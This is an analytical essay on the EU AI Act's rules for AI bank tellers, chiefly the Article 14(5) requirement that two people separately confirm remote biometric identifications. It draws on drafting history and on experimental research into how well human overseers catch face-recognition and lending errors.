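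If the passport gate is the better guide, people have to be actively involved in each search. The traveller takes part in proving who they are, but not in the search of the criminal database, which they may not know about. Likewise, a bank customer who looks into the camera to reach their account takes no part in the bank's search for criminals. This reading fits the purpose of the two-person rule well, because a false match with a list of fraudsters could lead the bank to freeze an honest customer's account or call the police.

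It also gets some support from the words "sole purpose" in point 1(a), since a bank that looks for fraudsters is doing more than confirming a claimed identity. That support is limited, because losing the exclusion for verification does not by itself turn a system into remote identification. The system must still identify people without their active involvement, and the Commission does not explain why the traveller at the gate isn't actively involved.

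If the stadium example is the better guide, people count as actively involved whenever they consciously present themselves to the camera, whichever list the operator then searches. Two more examples in the draft support this reading. In one, a public authority checks people entering a fenced-off area at a major event against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The Commission considers these people actively involved because they have to face the scanner, for example from a marked spot. In the other, police photograph a suspect in custody and search a database for the face. The Commission considers the suspect actively involved too, even though someone under arrest is not free to leave. This reading is also closer to Article 3, which does not distinguish between a list of customers and a list of criminals.

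The examples may be consistent if what matters is whether people know what kind of check they face. At the fenced-off area, notices tell people in advance about the biometric check, and football fans presumably know that the gate is meant to keep banned fans out. A traveller at a passport gate expects only a passport check. If that is the difference, a bank could avoid the two-person rule by telling customers about the list and having them stand in a marked spot, but not if it ran the same search in secret. The Commission does not draw this distinction itself. About notices, it explains only that informing people is not enough to make them actively involved.

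The bank couldn't avoid the problem by buying the fraud check as a separate product. When several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system so that providers can't escape the rules by splitting up their software. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud is in the entry on credit scoring, and point 1(a) has no equivalent. Recital 54 exempts biometric systems that serve only cybersecurity or data protection, but that probably doesn't cover a list of people who once cashed forged cheques.

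The stadium reading seems stronger because it fits the Act's wording better and most of the examples support it. A court could still choose the other reading, particularly if a bank had searched its list secretly and treated an innocent customer as a criminal. A cautious bank could have two people confirm any match with the list before it acts. Most customers would not match anyone on the list, so this would take far less work than confirming every log-in.

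### The final guidelines

The Commission could remove the contradiction in the final guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. In the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the companion to the Annex III draft, the Commission promised to consult the AI Board, where member states are represented, before adoption.

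No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still describes the text as a draft. The bank examples are therefore unchanged since May. A bank that relies on the Commission's web summary, *Biometrics*, may not notice the contradiction, because the summary includes the stadium example but not the passport gate one.

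### The ceiling camera

A ceiling camera that recognises people as they enter a branch meets all three conditions. It identifies them, they do nothing to take part, and it compares their faces with the bank's records. A sign on the door would not change this. Point 1(a) also applies on private property, so it doesn't matter that the branch belongs to the bank. The Commission gives the example of identifying a suspected burglar from a security camera on private property.

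The bank would therefore need two people to confirm each identification before acting on it. Even opening a customer's file before she reached the counter would arguably count as acting on it. She would probably give her name before two employees had finished comparing her face with the stored image.

A bank might present its entrance as a smart corridor for customers who have registered their faces. That description would fit only if the system did nothing except control access. A camera that identifies wealthy customers so that an adviser can greet them has a different purpose. In an open branch, it would also scan many people who had never registered.

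Data protection law may forbid the camera even if the AI Act allows it. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Enrolled customers could consent, but the camera also has to scan people who have not, such as a courier delivering a parcel, to check whether they are customers. Annex III covers biometric systems only where other EU or national law permits their use, and the Commission stresses that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful, so a bank that employs two checkers could still be breaking the law.

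### Credit and emotions

An AI teller that assesses individuals' credit is high-risk under point 5(b) of *Annex III* and needs the same ordinary oversight as the small-loans teller described earlier. Verifying the applicant's face first would not change that. Point 5(b) does not cover an AI teller that assesses only companies. According to the Commission, this is true even if the bank also checks the finances of an owner who is backing the company's loan.

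The last AI teller listens to a caller's voice, infers that the caller is angry and transfers the call to an employee. The Commission gives this kind of call-centre software as an example of high-risk emotion recognition under point 1(c), whether or not the software is meant to identify the customer. The bank needs ordinary oversight but no second person. If the AI teller judged a customer's mood only from typed messages, it would not be high-risk on this ground, because the content of text is not biometric data.

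The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) confirm that the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools does not extend to systems aimed at customers. The bank must still tell people that it is using emotion recognition on them. If the software keeps listening after a customer is transferred to an employee, it will start to analyse the employee's voice as well, and the Commission expects organisations to have safeguards against screening their own staff in this way.

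### How far Garicano's premise holds

Garicano said an AI bank teller would be high-risk if it "uses real-time biometric info". This condition is too broad, because a face log-in uses biometric data in real time and is not high-risk. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out delayed searches. If a bank searched last week's security footage for a suspected fraudster's face, two people would still have to confirm a match before the bank acted on it. Article 3 of the Act distinguishes real-time from delayed remote identification, but point 1(a) covers both. The distinction matters for the ban on police use, which is probably where Garicano got the phrase.

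There were no guidelines on this in October 2024, so a bank's lawyer could reasonably have advised that searching all enrolled customers for a face needed a two-person check, since such a search is clearly not one-to-one. The argument for requiring that check for an ordinary face log-in was much weaker, because the Act already excluded verification in point 1(a) and explained why in its recitals.

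Garicano's claim is therefore wrong for an ordinary AI bank teller, including one that recognises customers by their faces when they log in or step up to a counter. If the teller recognises people who have not presented themselves to it, for example with a ceiling camera, the claim holds in the sense that two people must confirm its identifications. The claim may also hold for a teller that checks customers against a list of fraudsters. Banks have little reason to use a ceiling camera to identify customers, because people who want to be served will usually say who they are.

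## What the two people have to do

Suppose a ceiling camera in a bank branch compares everyone who walks in with a list of known fraudsters. It identifies a woman near the door as Jana Kos, who cashed forged cheques at another branch last year. This is remote biometric identification, so the two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies. The bank may not act on the match until two people have checked it and both agree that the woman is Jana Kos. The rule doesn't require anyone to watch the camera, and the two people have nothing to confirm if it finds no match.

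### The wording of Article 14(5)

The rule covers any "action or decision" by the deployer. Freezing Kos's account would be a decision, and sending a guard to her would be an action. The rule applies whether software or a person takes the step, so a branch manager who personally decides to freeze the account also needs the two confirmations. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a paper in French, paraphrases the rule as a limit on automated measures and decisions, which is narrower than the Act's wording.

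The action or decision must be "on the basis of the identification resulting from the system". Griesel and Matschak's paraphrase adds the word "solely", which is not in the article. With that word, a bank could act after a single glance at the screen and argue that the match was only one of its reasons.

The phrase leaves the bank a simple way to avoid the rule. If staff ask every customer for a card and the woman hands over one in Kos's name, the bank can act on the card, because that identification did not come from the camera. It is less clear whether a guard may ask her for the card because of the match. Read literally, the article forbids even that until two people have confirmed who she is, although asking for the card would be the quickest way to find out.

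The two people confirm the identification. The non-binding summary that the Commission publishes above Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers instead to verifying "critical decisions". Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also describes a check on decisions, though it correctly places the check before the bank acts. Once two people have agreed that the woman is Kos, Article 14(5) does not require more than one employee to decide whether to freeze her account.

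Both people must have "verified and confirmed" the match, so either of them can block it. If the clerk recognises Kos but a colleague doubts it, the bank has only one confirmation and can't act on the match. The rule therefore guards against false matches but also blocks some correct ones. It doesn't help when the camera fails to recognise a fraudster, because there is then no identification to confirm.

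The words "at least two" create a possible loophole. If the colleague says no, the bank could ask a third employee and count a yes as the second confirmation. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent. Two people would both confirm a false match 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the bank could ask a third person whenever the first two disagreed, the figure would rise to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The article does not expressly forbid this, but a bank that kept asking until it had two confirmations would defeat the purpose of the rule.

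"Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system can't provide one of the confirmations, however accurate it is. The two people must also have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article does not define these terms, but someone checking faces presumably needs to be reasonably good at comparing them and to know how often the system is wrong. Authority must include the power to refuse confirmation. A trainee who would never contradict the branch manager could be recorded as the second person but would add very little to the check.

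The rule formally applies to the oversight measures that the provider builds into the system or identifies for the deployer to carry out. These measures must "ensure" that no one acts on a match before two people have confirmed it. A provider could lock the alert so that the system sends nothing to the guard or the accounts department until two employees have logged in and confirmed the match. It could instead describe the procedure in the instructions, which the bank must follow, and leave the bank to organise the check. The lock seems safer, since a busy branch can skip a written procedure.

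### What recital 73 adds

Recital 73 of the EU AI Act allows one of the two people to be "the person operating or using the system", which makes the rule less demanding than Garicano's essay suggests. If a clerk already handles the camera's alerts, the bank needs only one more person to confirm them.

The two people can also come from "one or more entities". The clerk's colleague could work for a security company or in a fraud office that serves two hundred branches. Neither the recital nor the article requires them to be in the same room, so the second person could view the two images and answer from another city.

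According to the recital, the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays". A bank can cite this to support a quick procedure, but not to leave out the second person, whom the article plainly requires. Some delay is necessary because the bank has to wait for both answers.

Under the recital, it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. *Article 12* of the Act already requires these systems to keep logs that cover, at a minimum, the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An inspector could find out who confirmed that the woman was Kos. But the list does not include how long each person looked or what was on the screen, so an inspector could not tell from a log that met only the minimum whether the second person had checked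 anything.

### What "separately" demands

The Act does not define "separately". AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, advises organisations to have a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people, but its commentary on paragraph 5 does not describe such a procedure. A bank could arrange the check in at least three ways.

In a blind check, the clerk and the fraud officer each compare the camera image with the stored photograph, and neither sees the other's answer until both have replied. The article clearly allows this, because the two comparisons are separate on any reading of the word.

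The text does not settle whether the bank could instead have the fraud officer open the case after the clerk and see that the clerk has already pressed "confirm". The recital's phrase "the separate verifications by the different persons" could allow this, since it may mean only that each person does their own check and leaves their own entry in the log. But lawmakers added "separately" to a Commission draft that already required two people to verify and confirm the match, and the word would add very little if it meant only that two people each had to do something.

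The Act probably allows the officer to see the clerk's answer but still requires the officer to compare the images. An officer who relies on the clerk has confirmed the match without verifying it. The minimum log would look the same whether or not the officer compared the images, so a cautious bank would hide the clerk's answer. That takes a small change to the software, so the recital's concern about burden is a weak argument against it.

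In the third arrangement, the two stand at one screen, talk it over and give a joint verdict. This is hard to reconcile with "separately", because two people took part in a single verification. The original draft would have allowed it. The final text does not settle whether the two may confer after each has recorded an answer. If the clerk says yes, the officer says no, and the officer gives way after a discussion, the bank has two confirmations on record. Whether the second one counts is uncertain, and the Act has no procedure for disagreements.

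Even in a blind check, where neither person sees the other's answer, both know that the system has named Jana Kos, because the bank has asked them to confirm this. Automation bias could therefore affect both in the same way. A bank could reduce this risk by showing each person several similar photographs and asking which one, if any, matches the woman at the door. Article 14(5) does not require this.

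### How the rule took shape

The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, required at least two people to verify and confirm the identification. It did not require them to do so separately or to have any particular qualifications, and it exempted no authority.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, made the next changes. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) is the text that ministers considered that December. It makes the check stricter by adding the word "separately", but also adds an exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. It contains most of what is now recital 73, including the passages on operators, burden and logs.

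Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, kept the Commission's wording and added only that the two people must have competence, training and authority. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document from that November, prints the three versions side by side with a draft compromise. The compromise combines the Council's "separately" with Parliament's qualifications and puts the exemption in square brackets to mark it as unsettled. The exemption survived the negotiations. All three institutions included a second person in their versions, so they never disputed the requirement that Garicano presents as absurd.

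The wording changed slightly after that document. The drafts banned action unless "this" had been verified, which could mean the identification or the decision. The final article replaced "this" with "that identification". Garicano quotes Recital 73, which kept the vaguer "this".

According to the recital, the reason for the rule is the harm a false match can do. In the example, an innocent woman who looks like Jana Kos could lose access to her money or have to explain herself to the police. She couldn't have prevented the mistake, because she didn't know the camera was checking her. By contrast, someone who fails a face log-in notices at once and can type a password.

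Adding a second person is a less convincing answer to the lawmakers' other worry, that errors may fall more heavily on some groups. If the system often confuses women from one ethnic group, and both checkers also find their faces hard to tell apart, those women will suffer most of the false matches that get through. The competence requirement could be read to cover this problem, but the article doesn't require a bank to test its checkers for it.

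### The exemption for police, border and asylum authorities

The second part of Article 14(5) lifts the requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum "where Union or national law considers" it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from law, so a police force can't grant it to itself. Without such a law, the police need two people, just as a bank does.

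The Act sets no test for what is disproportionate, so countries may reach different answers. One could exempt only urgent searches and another all police use. Paragraph 5 also does not require any substitute for the second person, although the other oversight duties in Article 14 still apply.

The official reasons are brief. Recital 73 mentions only the "specificities" of these areas. In 2022 the Council of the European Union wanted police to have an appropriate level of flexibility, subject to safeguards. A year later its Presidency, the member state chairing the talks, defended almost all the police exceptions in the draft, arguing that police must be able to keep using AI "in their vital work". According to the Council, the Presidency proposed a concession to fundamental rights. Police would register their high-risk systems in a non-public database, which may help a supervisor later but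 won't stop an officer from arresting the wrong person.

A better argument for the exemption is that a second check takes time and staff that the authorities may not have. If a camera at a railway station picks out a man who has abducted a child, he may be on a train before a second officer has looked at the image. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. In these situations a missed match can lead to a death, whereas a bank that misses a fraudster usually loses money.

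This supports an exemption for emergencies, but the Act allows a much wider one. Recital 73 solves much of the staffing problem, because the second person can work for another organisation and confirm the match remotely. A police force with a control room could usually find someone. A few minutes' delay would also hardly matter for many searches, such as comparing an asylum seeker's photograph with an old database.

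The objection to the exemption is that a false match does the most harm in these areas. A bank's mistake may freeze an account for a week, but a mistake by the authorities can get someone detained or lead to the refusal of an asylum claim, and the person affected may have no lawyer and not speak the language. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* calls the exemption open to criticism. In 2023, before the text was final, the digital rights group CDT Europe urged members of Parliament to reject every exemption in the Act that would affect groups such as migrants and refugees, as Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* reports.

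The objection is persuasive for searches that can wait. If lawmakers require a second person because false matches harm people, the duty should be hardest to avoid where the harm is worst. As it stands, a country could let the police arrest someone after only one person has checked the match, while still requiring a bank to have two people check a match before it greets a customer by name.

### The claim, corrected

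The rule covers fewer systems than Garicano claims and requires less of the two people. An accurate version of the opening line would be: "From December 2027, if an AI bank teller identifies people without their active involvement, two qualified people must separately confirm each identification before the bank acts on it, and one of them can be the employee who operates the teller."

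## How well one person catches an AI system's errors

A clerk who checks the ceiling camera's matches can wrongly confirm that an innocent customer is Jana Kos, or wrongly reject the match when the woman at the door really is Kos. Two figures therefore describe how well an overseer performs: the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer stops, and the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly overrules. A bank needs both figures, because a clerk who rejected every match would stop every error but make the camera useless.

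### Measuring an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the amount of suspicion they need before they object. Psychologists call the ability sensitivity and calculate it as

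d′ = z(share of wrong outputs stopped) − z(share of right outputs overruled)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a clerk stops 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. The branch manager then asks for more care, and the clerk starts to stop 90% of false matches. If the clerk is warier but no better at comparing faces, the share of true matches rejected rises to about 34%. A bank that counted only the errors stopped would wrongly conclude that the clerk had become better at the task.

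A bank can measure both shares by slipping cases with known answers into the clerk's normal work. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, suggest something similar for staff who check passport photographs. This is harder with refused loans, where the right answer stays unknown, but the bank could plant clerical errors in those cases, such as a misread payslip, and see whether the clerk notices.

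### Automation bias and rare errors

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that researchers had documented automation bias in aviation long before the AI Act mentioned it. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) describes two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A guard who stops looking at faces because he trusts the camera to catch any fraudster risks an error of omission. A clerk who confirms a match although the two chins are plainly different makes an error of commission, the only kind the two-person rule can prevent.

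People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared pairs of faces. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs showed two different people, and nearly 50% when only one pair in ten did. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites evidence that people also get considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session.

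This creates a problem for anyone who oversees a good system. Suppose an employee reviews 100 decisions a day by an AI loan teller that gets ten of them wrong. The supplier then improves the teller so that it gets only one wrong. The share of errors the employee catches falls from 75% to 50%, as in the face experiment. Both before and after the improvement, the employee wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions.

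| Average per 100 decisions | Older teller | Improved teller |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 1 |
| Errors the employee stops | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors that get through | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Right decisions wrongly overruled | 4.5 | 5 |

Customers are better off with the improved teller because fewer errors reach them. But the employee now wrongly overrules about ten correct decisions for each error stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are disastrous and a wrong overruling causes only a short delay. If an error and a wrong overruling do similar harm, the bank would do better to stop reviewing individual decisions and have the employee watch the totals instead.

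The ceiling camera may have the opposite problem. If a branch has 1,000 visitors a day, the camera wrongly flags one of them, and a listed fraudster comes in once a month, the clerk will see about twenty false alerts for every true one. The clerk gets plenty of practice and may start to dismiss alerts without looking. But frequent errors don't reliably make people sceptical. According to Green, London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

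### Checking faces

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of the clerk's task. In it, 801 untrained people reviewed false matches from four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each person judged twelve pairs of photographs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest software setting they would pass. At the most lenient level, where software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. A strict setting filters out the easy errors and leaves pairs of people who look alike. Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches.

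Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings can have unintended consequences where people review the results. Their own figures suggest that a bank should choose a strict setting anyway, because reviewers would accept far fewer false matches in total, even though they would miss a larger share of them. In a million comparisons between strangers, software set to one error in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accepted 8.5% would let through 85. Software set to one in 100,000 would produce ten, and reviewers who accepted 21% would let through about two.

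The rates in a bank could be better or worse. The researchers chose the most similar pairs at each level, so ordinary false matches may be easier to spot. They also chose the least similar true matches, and the many mismatched pairs may have made people more inclined to answer "different", so a third is probably too high for true matches in general. But every photograph was of passport quality. A ceiling camera films customers from above, in poor light, when they aren't looking at it, so monitors may do worse with its images.

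At the strictest level, the share of false matches that reviewers accepted also varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, although all four were about equally accurate. A bank could therefore ask suppliers how often their product makes mistakes and how often people catch them.

Experience seems to help little. White and colleagues tested 24 Australian passport officers who used face recognition software in their daily work. On each trial, an officer saw an applicant's photograph and eight similar photographs that the software had picked from a database of more than a million. The officer had 18 seconds to say which of the eight, if any, showed the applicant. The officers were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a group of untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right 69.1% of the time.

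These scores suggest a drawback of using a line-up of similar photographs to reduce automation bias. The line-up removes the hint but makes the task much harder, because the software fills it with the most similar faces it can find. The scores don't predict how well the bank's clerk would do, because the clerk has to judge one match instead of choosing among eight, and the clerk's photographs need not be years apart.

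Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years of service. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and again some did very well and others badly. A bank that wants a good checker should test candidates instead of choosing the longest-serving clerk.

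### When people see the machine's answer

The 801 reviewers never knew what the software had concluded, but the bank's clerk always does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of this knowledge by showing 376 volunteers twelve pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person.

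Without a label, volunteers mistook 19% of the mismatched pairs for the same person. This rose to 25% when the pairs were labelled "same person" and fell to 17% when they were labelled "different people". The labels did not measurably change d′, the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart, but did change how similar two faces had to look before volunteers judged them to be the same person. More volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's, yet labels from either source swayed them equally.

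A shift from 19% to 25% is real but modest. The algorithm's decisions influence people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. A blurred still from a ceiling camera may have a similar effect.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used a system with realistic accuracy. Their 129 participants looked at a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether the faces matched. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

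Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the system's help. They would have scored 92.3% by copying all of the system's answers, but they rejected many correct ones and accepted some wrong ones. On the pairs the system got wrong, seeing its answer lowered participants' accuracy by about 31% after a ten-second look and by about 45% after a shorter one, although the system made too few errors to show that time pressure caused the difference.

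When the system was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. Automation bias was therefore strongest in the hard cases, where an independent opinion would have been most useful. It occurred even though everyone in this experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's, which is a common remedy for the bias.

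Mueller and colleagues used software that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Every participant still overruled it at least once, so nobody scored 100%. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score, and so missed more of the rare mismatches. A provider could easily show the clerk how close a match came to the threshold.

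*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, published in January 2026, describes people as currently the weaker member of human–AI teams and suggests sending them only the cases in which the software is uncertain. A bank could do this with loans but not with remote biometric identification, because Article 14(5) requires people to confirm every match, however certain the system is.

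Another approach is to have the person and the software rate the faces independently and then combine their ratings. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, from February 2026, cites an earlier study in which one trained examiner and one algorithm reached perfect accuracy this way. That result depended on a specialist, and few bank branches employ one.

### Overseeing advice on loans

The closest evidence on lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran in Italy and Germany in 2023 with 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources.

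The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back, to imitate borrowing. They also added up as many sums as possible in five minutes, to imitate work. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used facts including gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out those two facts, which lowered their accuracy on loans from 91.7% to 84.5%.

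Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic, so a banker could see that an applicant had gained points for being male. The researchers also warned users of the generic models that relying on them could lead to discrimination. Bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

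The professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice, but those who received it earned no more than those who worked without it.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair models and turned into discrimination against women with the generic ones. The overseers overruled a lot of useful advice and also failed to stop the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They found that professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally with or without AI.

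Nobody in the experiment applied for a real loan, and the sums were only a few euros. The pay also rewarded participants for choosing people who repaid, not for treating applicants equally. A specialist whose job was to look for discrimination might have done better. But a bank that assigns oversight to its ordinary loan officers will probably give them similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

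*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, recommends going beyond human checks of AI suggestions. The Centre is a service of the European Commission, which had itself proposed Article 14 less than four years earlier.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green, then at the University of Michigan, used findings like these to argue against oversight rules in general. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms, including the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. These policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversees them.

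The argument starts from the premise that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Some follow bad advice, and others overrule good advice. American judges, for example, regularly detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool had recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Of the usual remedies, explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the task itself is at fault. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to correct it.

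Green infers from this that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. Green argues that if a court would not accept a tool without human oversight, there is little evidence to justify accepting it with oversight. If an agency expects its staff to overrule an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

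The last premise is that oversight rules shift blame. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after face recognition software produced a false match. The software companies blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it. Green concludes that policymakers should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard and instead require institutions to justify their algorithms before using them.

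In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

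Most of this research concerns systems that give a single answer, such as a score or a match. Someone who oversees a conversational AI bank teller has to judge whole conversations and, if the teller can move money, its actions too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the common models of oversight assume a person who receives a classifier's output. The overseer of a system that acts needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. For example, a customer who empties an account on a Friday night may be a fraud victim or may be buying a car.

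### When oversight works

Green's first premise is true if "reliably" means nearly always, but much less convincing if the premise is taken to mean that oversight achieves little. In the 2026 face study, people with no training rejected about 80% of the false matches at the strictest level. A bank would have a false sense of security if it expected its clerk to catch everything, but it could plan around a known catch rate.

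Many of the experiments also remove what would help an overseer most. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes one account in which overseers are effective only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know what is going on (epistemic access), are in a state to pay attention (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An online participant who has two seconds to look at two strangers lacks at least some of these.

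Having information that the machine lacks probably makes the biggest difference to how well a person catches its errors. The best-known success, which Green acknowledges, comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. The staff hear from the person reporting a family, so they can check the algorithm's score against other information. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, likewise argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can phone an applicant and learn, for example, that a salary payment is missing because of parental leave.

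The clerk who checks the ceiling camera has much less information. If Article 14(5) rules out even asking the woman for her card at this stage, both checkers can only compare photographs, which people do poorly.

More information can also do harm. The professionals in the lending experiment believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, and some used their freedom to decide to favour people like themselves. The child-welfare staff had less freedom. The county trained them and required a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Overseers need enough authority to change a wrong decision, but more may not be better, since having to give reasons may stop them from changing right ones.

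More time improves accuracy up to a point. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy rose from 70.2% when people had two seconds to look to 73.7% when they had ten seconds. White and colleagues note that specialist examiners' advantage is clearest when they can look for longer. Spending ten minutes on each match would be manageable if the camera produced one alert a day.

The evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. White and colleagues cite studies in which people became better at matching faces after learning which answers were right, and suggest that this may partly explain the examiners' success. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found no such learning over several rounds with a poor algorithm. Learning to compare faces may be easier than learning when to distrust a machine. A bank can also give feedback only on decisions where it eventually learns the right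 answer. It usually finds out whether a suspected fraudster was one, but never whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. Under Article 22, a person's real involvement can exempt a decision from the rule. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards on accuracy, data and risk management, which the bank cannot escape by adding an overseer. A provider may still do less about accuracy because a person is supposed to catch the errors.

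Some defenders of oversight also value it for reasons other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy. A customer who has lost access to an account may reasonably want to speak to someone who can understand the problem and has to answer for the decision. This is a good reason to have a person available, but it doesn't show that the person would notice a false match.

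The warning about blame is harder to answer. The Act fines the bank, not the clerk, for failing in its duties. But after a wrongful accusation, a bank that kept only the minimum log could immediately name the employees who had confirmed the match. Those employees would have no record of how many other alerts were waiting, and little other evidence that nobody could have done the job properly.

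## Whether a second person adds protection

Suppose the clerk who checks the ceiling camera's alerts stops 80% of its false matches and wrongly confirms the other 20%. The two-person rule adds a fraud officer who is equally accurate. The number of false matches that still get through depends on whether the officer wrongly confirms the same ones as the clerk, and on whether either of them tries less hard because the other is also checking.

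### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each person misses a share m of false matches. The two checks are independent if the officer is equally likely to miss a false match whether or not the clerk missed it. Both people then miss a given false match with probability m². Here m is 0.2, so 4% of false matches would get through instead of 20%. Safety researchers call this use of a second checker human redundancy, after the backup components that engineers build into machines.

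If each person misses a share m of the errors, adding a second person reduces the share missed by m − m², which is largest when each misses half. If the first person already catches 99% of the errors, a second can catch very few more.

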